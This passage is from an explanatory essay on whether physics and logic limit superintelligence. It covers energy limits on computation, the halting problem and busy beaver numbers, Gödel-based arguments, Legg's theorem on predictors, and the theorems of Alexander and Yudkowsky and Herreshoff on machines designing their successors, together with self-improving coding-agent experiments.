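| Brain, low estimate | 20 W | 10^13 | 4 × 10^20 | 7.6 |
| Brain, middle estimate | 20 W | 10^15 | 4 × 10^20 | 5.6 |
| Brain, high estimate | 20 W | 10^17 | 4 × 10^20 | 3.6 |
| AI chip | 1,000 W | 2.5 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^22 | 7.9 |
| Data center | 1 GW | 2.5 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^28 | 7.9 |

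The data center is no closer to the limit than the chip, because it is made of many chips. The brain is about 200 times as efficient as the chip on the middle estimate, and twice as efficient on the low estimate. On either estimate, both are far below the Landauer limit, at which a 20-watt machine would outperform the whole data center.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. If the energy efficiency of chips improved at the same rate, it would reach the physical limit in about 45 years.

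### Can a machine avoid the energy cost?

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to get from erased bits to intelligence itself. Suppose a system scores I on some set of tasks and has to erase at least N bits to do so. Perrier assumes that I can be at most αN, where α is the most intelligence that an algorithm can extract from each erasure. Real hardware wastes energy, so it uses F times the Landauer minimum. Dividing energy by intelligence then gives:

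energy per unit of intelligence ≥ F × kT ln 2 / α

Engineers can therefore reduce the energy that intelligence requires by making hardware less wasteful or by finding algorithms that do more with each erasure. Once F reaches 1, only better algorithms help. But nobody knows how large α can be, so the formula does not give a figure for the energy required. Perrier also acknowledges that it is unclear how generally the link between intelligence and erasure holds. The argument for the link is that planning merges possible histories and overwrites memories, and both processes are irreversible.

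Reversible computing challenges that link. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, nobody can tell which of three possible inputs it received, so it has lost information. A Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information, and if the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation with reversible steps. It works out the answer, copies it, then runs backwards to clear its working memory, recovering the energy it used. If planning is a calculation, a computer can do it this way too.

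Reversible computing has no fixed minimum energy use, but reversible programs need extra memory and steps, and the heat approaches zero only as the machine's speed does. Correcting errors still requires erasing bits. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less heat than ordinary ones, but no reversible computer yet competes with ordinary chips.

Thermodynamics also limits learning. Takahashi and Hayashi show that a machine can copy information into blank memory with almost no heat, but someone has to supply the blank memory. A machine that reuses its own memory has to clear it first, so it can learn at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits about its environment per joule of heat. In their worked example, a language model with a billion parameters compresses a billion-token text better than one with 410 million, gaining about 0.1 bits per extra joule of training. That figure depends heavily on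 the length of the text, but no reasonable length would bring it near the limit. They conclude that the diminishing returns in AI training today come from algorithms and engineering, not from thermodynamics.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain is about six orders of magnitude short of the limit on energy efficiency, which is close to the middle estimate in the table. Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit. The difference matters for an intelligence explosion because it determines how much more efficient hardware could become after machines match the brain. Hardware could improve by about a million times on Yudkowsky's estimate, but by at most about ten times on Cannell's.

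Cannell accepts Landauer's limit but thinks useful computing costs much more:

- Reliability: a switch that uses only the Landauer minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts, goes wrong about half the time. Making errors very rare takes about 1 electronvolt, 50 times as much.
- Wiring: Cannell models a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometer long, each of which must spend this energy to pass a bit along. Sending a bit one millimeter then costs about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^(−15) joules), or 10 with heavy error correction. Real chip wires use about this much. For all the brain's wiring, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt.
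- Synapses: an analog multiplication with 8-bit precision needs around 100,000 charged particles. Over the whole brain, this adds another 0.1 to 1 watt.

Cannell thinks the brain uses about 10 watts for computing, which leaves little room for improvement. He also defends the brain's slowness, because a machine with the same layout running at a billion cycles per second would need 10 megawatts. He therefore thinks a superintelligence on ordinary hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware.

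The best-known rebuttal to Cannell is *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil. DaemonicSigil argued that a reliable bit needs a lot of energy to hold its state, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication can also be digital rather than analog. The Landauer minimum for an 8-bit digital multiplication is under 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of about 6,000 for an 8-bit multiplication. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell replied that he had only meant conventional computers, which do not recover energy from erased bits, and agreed that he should say so more consistently.

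Even that narrower claim drew objections in a prize contest that Cannell helped fund. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) describes the winning entries. Steven Byrnes objected to the tiles because the voltage on a short wire rises everywhere at almost the same time, so no tile copies a bit from its neighbor. A contestant called spxtr tested the model on an ordinary coaxial cable 100 meters long. With an input of one watt, the cable loses 0.9 watts as heat and can carry 160 billion bits per second. That comes to about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. The organizer, a self-described layman who had given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more skeptical of it.

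The thick cable example shows that the energy chip wires use is set by engineering constraints, not by a law of physics. It does not show that chip designers can save this energy, because a chip wire differs from a thick cable. Cannell's figures may still be a fair guide to the next few generations of chips.

Even if Cannell is right about the brain's efficiency, a machine can use far more power than a brain does. A gigawatt data center uses as much as 50 million brains. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* also doubted that hardware was the crux, since better algorithms could start an intelligence explosion whether or not chips were still improving. Cannell thinks the brain's software is efficient too, but admits that this part of his argument is weaker. He was arguing against a sudden explosion on existing hardware, and still expected "crazy transformative" progress, with a singularity around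 2048.

### Dettmers's hardware wall

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025) argues that distant limits may not matter if engineers can't get anywhere near them. Dettmers, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is known for methods that let people run and train large models on modest hardware.

The argument starts from the limits on moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but numbers still have to travel from memory to where the arithmetic happens, and Dettmers says the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. A manufacturer could easily put far more arithmetic units on a chip, but the memory could not supply them with data fast enough. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (Hennessy, 2026) puts the energy for one access to memory outside the chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The chip in the table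 above uses 4 picojoules per operation on average, so it can make at most one such access every few hundred operations.

Dettmers combines this with the general claim that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. For years, exponential improvements in chips provided those resources. He thinks this ended around 2018, when GPUs reached their best performance for the money. Since then, in his view, the gains have come from tricks that work only once, such as storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. In December 2025, he estimated that scaling could continue for one or two more years.

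He is right that such tricks run out. According to NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, using 4 bits per number instead of 8 makes training 1.9 times as fast and triples a chip's peak speed when running a model. The number of bits can be halved only twice more, because each number would then be a single bit.

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) presents a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Fu thinks the industry uses only about 20% of its existing hardware's capacity in training and often under 10% when running models. Better software could therefore yield another tenfold improvement. But that gain also works only once, so it would only postpone the limit.

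Genewein and colleagues give figures that are a bigger problem for Dettmers. Besides the 1.5-fold yearly growth in computing power per dollar, they report that spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the computation algorithms need for the same result falls three- to sixfold a year. If chips stopped improving, the other two trends would still multiply effective computing power by at least 7.5 a year. Spending can't grow that fast for long, so the dispute depends on how long algorithms can keep improving. Dettmers expects diminishing returns there too, because most new ideas in a mature field refine old ones, and he considers the transformer, the design behind most large AI models, close to physically optimal. Even if it is, that limit would apply to today's kind of digital chips, and one of Dettmers's readers suggested analog hardware as a way around it.

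Dettmers also argues that human intelligence has reached a physical boundary, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support a fetus with a larger brain. This limit may explain why people are not more intelligent, but it does not apply to a machine that gets its energy from a power station. Dettmers still considers AI useful, and a month later he advised readers to let AI agents write more than 90% of their code and text.

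### Intelligence per operation

The physical bounds limit how many operations a computer can perform, so they would be less restrictive if an algorithm got more intelligence out of each operation. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued in Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* that such gains can't continue forever. He used the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who runs a computer program by hand, following written rules and shuffling cards. If the program were a superintelligence that kept improving its own code, the man could be given more cards, but he couldn't move them any faster.

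Hall counts speed as part of intelligence and divides intelligence by the number of operations per second. If better code could raise this ratio without limit, a man running the code by moving one card at a time could eventually run a mind that thought as fast as a person, or faster. Hall considers this clearly impossible and concludes that the ratio has an upper bound.

The conclusion holds up, at least for conversation. Answering a 100-word question requires reading it, which takes at least 100 seconds for a man who handles one card per second. He could not save time by having a card for every possible question, each with a brilliant answer written on it. Even with only ten plausible choices for each word, that would take 10^100 cards, more than the Bekenstein bound allows any machine of reasonable size to store.

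Hall's bound is very loose, though. He puts the room's handicap at about a quadrillion to one, so his argument only rules out algorithms that make up for a slowdown of that size. It doesn't rule out an algorithm a million times better than the brain's, because the man in the room would still be far too slow using it.

A finite machine can perform only so many operations, and each operation can contribute only so much intelligence, so the machine's intelligence has a ceiling. This rules out infinite intelligence and endless growth on a fixed supply of matter and energy. The laws of physics also rule out a planet-sized mind whose distant parts exchange signals every microsecond. They do not rule out a gigawatt machine running at the Landauer limit, which even without reversible computing would perform 200 billion times as many operations per second as the table's highest estimate for the brain.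 How much more intelligent that would make it depends on how hard the remaining problems are and how much data it has to learn from.

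## Do Gödel's and Turing's theorems limit machines more than people?

Even a computer with unlimited energy and memory could not solve every problem. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no workable list of axioms settles every question about whole numbers. Five years later, Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Some skeptics conclude that people have a kind of insight that machines can never have, and others conclude that superintelligence is impossible.

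### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten soon stops, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever. It can be much harder to tell whether other programs will stop. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. It would stop only if the conjecture is false, and mathematicians spent at least 280 years without finding out whether it is.

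The halting problem asks for a single program that answers every question of this kind. Harper (2026), in *Infinities, impossibilities, and the man in the white linen suit*, compares Turing's proof that there is no such program to a fortune-teller whose customer always does the opposite of what she predicts. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose a program called Checker can read any program and always correctly output "stops" or "runs forever".
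2. Write a program called Saboteur that contains a copy of Checker and runs it on Saboteur's own code. If Checker outputs "stops", Saboteur goes into an endless loop. If Checker outputs "runs forever", Saboteur stops.
3. Either output is wrong about Saboteur, so Checker cannot exist.

The theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is never wrong. As Harper points out, programmers routinely use software that predicts how most programs will behave. A checker could also output "don't know" for Saboteur without contradiction. The theorem also doesn't identify any particular program whose behavior nobody could ever work out.

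### Incompleteness

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem covers any system of axioms and rules of proof that meets these conditions:

- A program can generate the axioms, so a computer can check whether a proof is valid.
- The system is strong enough to prove basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.
- The system is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

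For every such system, there is some statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel found a way to code statements as numbers and used it to build an arithmetical sentence that amounts to "This sentence has no proof". A proof of it in the system would lead to a contradiction, so if the system is consistent, there is no proof and the sentence is true.

The halting problem leads to a similar result. Suppose a system proved only true statements about programs and could prove, for each program, whether it stops. A computer could then determine whether any given program stops by listing the system's proofs until it reached the relevant one. Turing showed that no computer can determine this for every program, so there must be some programs for which the system cannot prove either answer.

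Gödel's second theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency. A stronger system might prove the first system's consistency, but then someone could ask whether the stronger system is consistent.

### How far can anyone get with an unsolvable problem?

The busy beaver numbers, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, show what an undecidable problem is like in practice. They are defined for Turing machines that use only 0s and 1s and have n states, meaning n rows in their table of rules. Some of these machines run forever when started on a tape full of 0s. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before it stops.

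Anyone who knew S(n) could run each n-state machine for S(n) steps and know that any machine still running would never stop. So no program can compute S(n) for every n. A program that outputs only correct values can give them for only finitely many n. Someone who knew S(1,000), for example, could find every earlier value by running all the smaller machines for S(1,000) steps, so a program that gave correct values for infinitely many n would yield all of them.

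People have nevertheless got further than the experts expected. Radó wrote in 1963 that finding S(4) seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady proved 20 years later that it is 107, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove S(5) to be 47,176,870. An online collaboration, mostly of people outside universities, proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how they determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines eventually halts. No program can do this for every possible machine, so they wrote many programs that each handled a large family. Thirteen machines were not covered by any of these programs and needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps. Coq, a program that checks proofs, verified the whole argument.

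S(6) was still unsolved in late November 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. One obstacle is a six-state machine called Antihydra, which in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly applies a simple rule. It multiplies an even number by 3/2, and it multiplies an odd number by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. Antihydra stops only if, at some point, it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, the probability that it ever stops has more than 224 million zeros after the decimal point. But nobody has proved that it never stops, and the problem resembles the notoriously hard Collatz conjecture. Aware of Brady's example, Blanchard and colleagues jokingly predict that nobody will ever prove S(6).

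Mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics from the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZF, but beyond some point these axioms also can't determine the busy beaver numbers. Mathematicians can build a Turing machine that goes through every proof in ZF and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF cannot prove that it does. ZF therefore can't prove the value of S(n) for a machine of that size.

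BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* traces the search for the smallest machine of this kind. The first one, in 2016, had 7,910 states, and by August 2025 the record was 432. In October 2026 it fell four times in ten days, to 335, 254, 230 and 215, and the last three results involved ChatGPT, Claude or both. The first value that ZF cannot prove is therefore between S(6) and S(215). Aaronson guessed in 2020 that it comes no later than S(20), and in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* he considers lowering the guess to S(7), S(8) or S(9).

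A mathematician who is confident that ZF is consistent can move even this limit by adding that statement as an axiom. The new system proves at once that the 215-state machine never stops. It has a last provable value of its own, as does every system after it, and no system has the highest.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose thought that Gödel's theorem separates people from machines. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

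1. Suppose that some machine is equivalent to a person's mathematical reasoning. The statements it can prove then form a system that Gödel's theorem covers.
2. There is a true statement that this machine cannot prove, called its Gödel sentence.
3. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the two are not equivalent. The same goes for any other machine.

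The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that much too. To drop the "if", the person has to know that the system is consistent. Since the system is supposed to describe the person's own reasoning, they would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, identify as a core objection to the argument that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Careful people have been wrong about this. Gottlob Frege spent years developing axioms as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

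People may therefore be machines without being able to tell which ones. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* attributes a similar view to Gödel, who thought that "no person will ever learn his theory", although such a theory might exist.

We can also easily construct a question that a particular person cannot answer correctly. Suppose we ask Anna to reply yes or no to "Will Anna's reply be no?" Either reply is wrong. Bob can answer correctly after hearing her reply, because the question isn't about his own, but this doesn't make him more intelligent than Anna.

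Another reply is that machines can make mistakes. Gödel's theorem applies to consistent systems, and a machine that guesses and corrects its errors may not be consistent. Defenders of Lucas and Penrose might answer that people's mistakes don't matter because people eventually settle on conclusions they are sure of. But the machine would then also have to be judged by its settled conclusions, and someone would still need to know that the person's settled conclusions never contradict each other.

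A machine can also add axioms. If it adds one stating that its old system is consistent, it can prove that system's Gödel sentence, but the new system has a Gödel sentence of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan object that this only moves the problem to the new system. That is true, but a person trying to stay ahead of the machine has to judge whether each new system is consistent, which gets harder as the systems get more complicated.

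*Are people smarter than machines?* (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2020) argues that the question of whether a machine can emulate human abilities is not well defined. If so, neither step 1 nor the claim that a machine has matched people in every respect has a clear meaning.

### Trusting a machine that is never wrong

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a narrower theorem, that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every instance of a task for which a person has a provably correct solution.

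The proof adapts the Saboteur. For any AI system, one can construct a new program that takes as input another program and a supposed record of the AI's work on it. If the record is genuine and certifies that the input program always stops, the new program runs the input program and returns a different output. Otherwise it stops immediately. If the AI is accurate, the new program always stops, because it only runs programs that stop. But the AI can never certify this. If it did, someone could give the new program its own code and the record of the certification, and its output would have to differ from itself. People who trust the AI to be accurate can therefore prove that the new program always stops, but the AI can't.

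People's advantage here comes from assuming that the AI is accurate. A second AI that made the same assumption could write the same proof, so the result gives people no special status. The definition of "human-level" is also extremely demanding, since one missed instance disqualifies a system. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and say they are not trying to show that people reason better than machines in general. But allowing some error does not easily avoid this limit, because they show that a similar result holds for systems that only have to get probabilities right to within 25 percentage points.

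Mind Matters (2024), a website critical of claims about machine intelligence, raises the possibility that people are "halting oracles", non-mechanical things that can tell whether any given program will stop. Its evidence is that people could solve about 85% of a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI, while the best program at the time could solve only 30%. But solving more puzzles than a program does is not evidence of an ability that no program could have. A halting oracle could also settle Goldbach's conjecture immediately by inspecting a 25-state Turing machine that stops only if the conjecture is false, and nobody has ever shown an ability like that.

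### Does the halting problem rule out superintelligence?

On September 7, 2026, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA published *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence"), which claims that a formula from the 1930s has refuted the main myth about AI. The article repeats a story from the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which cites the science magazine Futura. It argues that any AI is a computing system, so the halting problem applies to it and some problems will always be beyond it. It concludes that this refutes the idea of a technological singularity, in which machines that teach themselves end up solving every problem.

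The argument is sound up to the last step. It would refute a prediction that machines will solve every problem, but superintelligence only requires machines to be far better than people. To show that the halting problem limits machines to about the human level, a skeptic would have to show that people already solve nearly all the solvable cases, and nothing in Turing's proof suggests this.

Much of an undecidable problem can still be solved, as work on six-state Turing machines shows. There are about 33 billion of these machines after duplicates are removed, and by 2025 only about 1,214 of them, or one in 27 million, had not been shown either to halt or to run forever. An AI that settled the rest and then got stuck on the seven-state machines would be limited by Turing's theorem but still far ahead of any living mathematician.

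In a more famous case, programmers encoded the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as a 744-state Turing machine that stops only if the hypothesis is false. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the help of Claude, so the machine never stops. Linford (2026) reports in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* that volunteers certified the 17-million-line proof within a day. Turing's theorem applies to Claude, but it did not prevent Claude from helping to settle whether this particular machine stops.

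AI has also begun to contribute to the study of these limits. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, GPT-6 Astra devised a new argument about the strength of a set theory called New Foundations, and Claude turned it into a proof that a computer could check. The result was a 192-state machine that stops only if New Foundations is inconsistent.

InternetUA also argues that no AI could fully verify that another AI is safe, based on a theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice. Rice extended Turing's result from stopping to any other question about what programs do, so no program can check every program for harmful behavior. Again, the theorem rules out only a checker that works on every program. An engineer needs to verify just one, and can design it to be easy to verify. The researchers who proved the value of S(5) did this when they proved their own programs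 correct before using them. It is harder to say whether an AI could do the same for a successor more intelligent than itself.

### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

Solomonoff induction, the prediction method used in AIXI, can be written in a few lines of mathematics, but no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that no computable method can be both nearly as simple and nearly as powerful.

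In his setup, a predictor is a program that reads the first part of a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It can use unlimited time, memory and data. Complexity again means the length in bits of the shortest program.

Every predictor has a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because flipping a digit takes very little code. So a predictor with a complexity of 100 bits fails on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 100 bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more.

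Such predictors exist, and they need not be much longer than n bits. Of all the programs up to n bits long, some produce digits forever and the rest eventually stop producing them. If a predictor has the number of endless programs built into it, it can run all the programs side by side until that many have produced enough digits. It then takes its next guess from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Eventually, its guesses are always right. Finding that number is difficult, because counting the endless programs in general would require solving the halting problem.

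Legg then shows that mathematical proof cannot identify the most powerful predictors. Suppose a consistent set of axioms could prove that some specific program learns every sequence up to a complexity of one million bits. A short program could search through all the proofs until it found this one, then output the predictor. The search program would need only about 20 bits to specify the number one million, plus a fixed amount of code. But the predictor has a complexity of at least about a million bits, so no short program can output it, and therefore the proof cannot exist. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible at around 1,000 bits, about the length of a short text message.

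This is a limit on proof, and it leaves open whether someone could build a powerful predictor and find by testing that it works well. Legg expected that developing very general prediction algorithms would have to become mainly experimental. Companies now develop large AI models in much this way, training and testing them without being able to prove how capable they are. Legg also extends the results to agents that choose actions, because choosing well depends on predicting what will follow.

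The sequences that require complex predictors are very unusual. Legg proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2^n steps to compute, once n is large enough. For n = 400, 2^n exceeds Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations for the whole universe. A sequence too hard for this predictor must take at least 2^n steps for infinitely many n, so Legg calls such sequences practically impossible to compute. The short predictor is also far too slow to use, so computing time is a more pressing limit than the complexity of the program.

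Legg's theorem sets no maximum for intelligence, because for any level of complexity there is a predictor that can learn every sequence up to that level. But any system of fixed complexity has a ceiling. If the brain is a computable predictor, people have a ceiling too, whereas designers can keep raising a machine's by adding memory and data.

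## Can a machine design one more intelligent than itself?

People can raise the limit on a machine's intelligence by adding memory and data, but in an intelligence explosion machines would have to make the improvements themselves. Some skeptics argue that this is impossible in principle, because a designer must already have everything that it puts into its design. Logicians and information theorists have turned this intuition into theorems. The theorems are sound, but they apply to real AI only if it meets their assumptions.

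### Alexander's theorem

The most precise version comes from Samuel Allen Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019). The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a machine always ranks lower in intelligence than the machine that designed it.

His scale uses ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after all the whole numbers. It is followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and after all of those, ω·2. Counting down from any ordinal always ends, even though counting up can go on forever. From ω, for example, the first step down must land on a whole number, such as a million, which leaves at most a million more steps.

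Alexander represents ordinals with programs that print other programs. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints only the program for 0 stands for 1, a program that prints only the program for 1 stands for 2, and so on. A program that prints all of these, one after another forever, stands for ω. In general, an ordinal program prints only ordinal programs, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals those programs stand for.

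Writing programs for larger and larger ordinals requires spotting the pattern in the previous ones and going beyond it. Alexander argues that this takes creativity and an ability to generalize, so he uses it to measure intelligence. A machine's intelligence level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a program.

Call the designer Parent and its creation Child. The proof takes four steps:

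1. Imagine ordering Child to spend eternity listing all the ordinal programs it knows.
2. Parent knows Child's code, so it can write a program, List, that would print exactly the same things. It doesn't need to run either program.
3. Parent knows that Child is truthful, so it knows that everything List prints really is an ordinal program. List is therefore an ordinal program too, and Parent knows this.
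4. List stands for an ordinal greater than any that Child knows, so Parent's level is higher than Child's.

If Child knew programs for all the whole numbers and nothing more, for instance, List would stand for ω.

When each machine in a line designs the next in this way, their levels form a descending sequence of ordinals, so the line must end. Even if ordinals are rejected as a measure of intelligence, there can be no endless line of machines in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next. Alexander concluded that an intelligence explosion is at least "not a foregone conclusion".

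### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on four assumptions:

- Both machines are truthful, so none of the mathematics they claim to know is false.
- Each machine knows every logical consequence of what it knows.
- Parent knows Child's complete code.
- Parent knows that Child is truthful.

The assumption about logical consequences excludes most of what people mean by greater intelligence. Perfect play in chess follows from the rules, so a machine that satisfied this assumption and knew the rules would already know perfect play. It also excludes speed. In a follow-up, *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) accepts that Child may be faster and better at solving problems, perhaps so much faster that Parent could never feasibly simulate it. Descendants might seem more and more capable while their mathematical knowledge shrank, and an intelligence explosion of that kind could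 still transform the world.

Real AI development also violates the theorem's assumptions about truthfulness. A company has the complete code of its language model, but the model makes mathematical mistakes, and nobody can prove which of its answers are correct. The theorem doesn't cover a designer that tests its creation and finds it right most of the time, or even one that copies itself. A result by the logician William Reinhardt implies that a truthful machine that knows its own code cannot know that it is truthful. It therefore cannot know that an exact copy is truthful either, though it can still make the copy. The theorem restricts which successors a machine can know to be truthful, and a machine may be able to build many others.

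Child might also learn from the world after Parent has built it. Alexander addresses this by telling Parent everything Child has observed before comparing the two. Parent then ranks higher, but only with the benefit of Child's experience. Child may still have passed the level Parent had when it finished the design.

Alexander points out an exception for designers who collaborate. Suppose two machines each write half of Child's code and keep it secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust Child, but neither knows all of its code, so the theorem doesn't apply. He compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, under which no line of organisms can fertilize itself forever without an occasional cross. But if a single machine built both designers and can work out their child's code and truthfulness, the child still ranks below that original machine. Alexander speculates that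 people who wanted to keep AI under control could therefore allow only one to exist.

Large AI projects resemble the exception, since no single engineer knows all the code and training data, though one could object that the whole team counts as one designer. The lack of any proof of truthfulness is a stronger reason to think the theorem doesn't apply.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a related difficulty for machines that act only on proof. When he announced their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explained why anyone would want such a machine. If a machine modifies itself 100 times, and each change carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, it has a 37% chance of avoiding one. Testing can reduce the risk of each change but can't eliminate it. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so the risk doesn't build up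 with each change.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. Instead, it needs to prove that whatever the successor proves to be safe is safe. Since the two share their axioms, the agent would be proving that its own proofs can be trusted.

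A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents a consistent system from proving, for every statement S, that "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true". If the system can prove this conditional for a particular S, it can also prove S. When S is "0 = 1", for example, proving the conditional would amount to proving that the system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids.

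The agent could still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show that in one formal model the obstacle blocks even obviously safe rewrites. Naive ways of removing it lead to what they call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off an important task forever because it can always prove that a later version of itself will do it.

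There are better ways around the obstacle. A 2017 forum post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, proposes that an agent accept any successor that provably wouldn't fail sooner than the agent itself. An exact copy passes, and so do some modified versions. The agent only has to prove that the successor is no worse, not that the agent itself is safe. If the axioms are sound and the agent cannot fail on its first step, it never fails. After one safe step, it can at worst hand over to a successor that is also safe for one step, so the agent is safe for two steps, and so on.

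Another way around the obstacle is to stop demanding certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't affect agents that reason with probabilities. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would preserve their properties over time.

The obstacle concerns guarantees that a machine will stay safe as it changes, and Yudkowsky never presented it as a limit on intelligence. Developers who are willing to go without such guarantees can and do ignore it. Yudkowsky called the paper "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" and offered it as a simple problem that anyone hoping to build a stable self-modifying AI should be able to solve. A commenter doubted even that, because real AI could take a vast number of forms and this model seemed very unlikely to fit it.

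### Proof or testing

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Schmidhuber (2003) introduced, is the purest example of a machine that requires proof before it changes itself. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the rewards it is designed to collect and any available information about its environment. While one part of the program works on the task, another searches for a proof that a rewrite would bring more reward than leaving the code alone, and makes the rewrite if it finds one.

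If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for other rewrites, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better one isn't worthwhile. This lets the machine avoid local maxima, one of the obstacles Chalmers lists. But it must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, however large. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either".

Engineers, however, routinely improve machines without proofs. An extra search tool may or may not help a coding assistant, depending on the model and the task, and the practical way to find out is to try it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-modifying system built on this principle.

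The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads the records of its own test, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

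After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the real software problems in a test set called SWE-bench, up from 20%. It had gained better editing tools and now tried several solutions before choosing one. Two of the changes that led to this agent lowered the score at first, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have missed it. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. This suggests the improved agents were also better at making improvements, which is the feedback Good's argument requires.

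The experiment is still a long way from an intelligence explosion. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the procedure for choosing agents stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities limit the system. But the final agent's code also worked with a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of the problems with it and 19% with the original agent's code. A successor system in *Hyperagents* (2026) can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants.

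*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) is more pessimistic. It finds that self-improvement by current systems levels off, that their checks on their own work are fragile, and that they change themselves only superficially. Its evidence that models fail to correct their own answers comes from studies published in 2023 and 2024, when models were much weaker. Leveling off is a weakness of particular methods, but it gives no reason to think every method must level off, which an argument from logic would have to show.

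### Can a sealed machine add information to itself?

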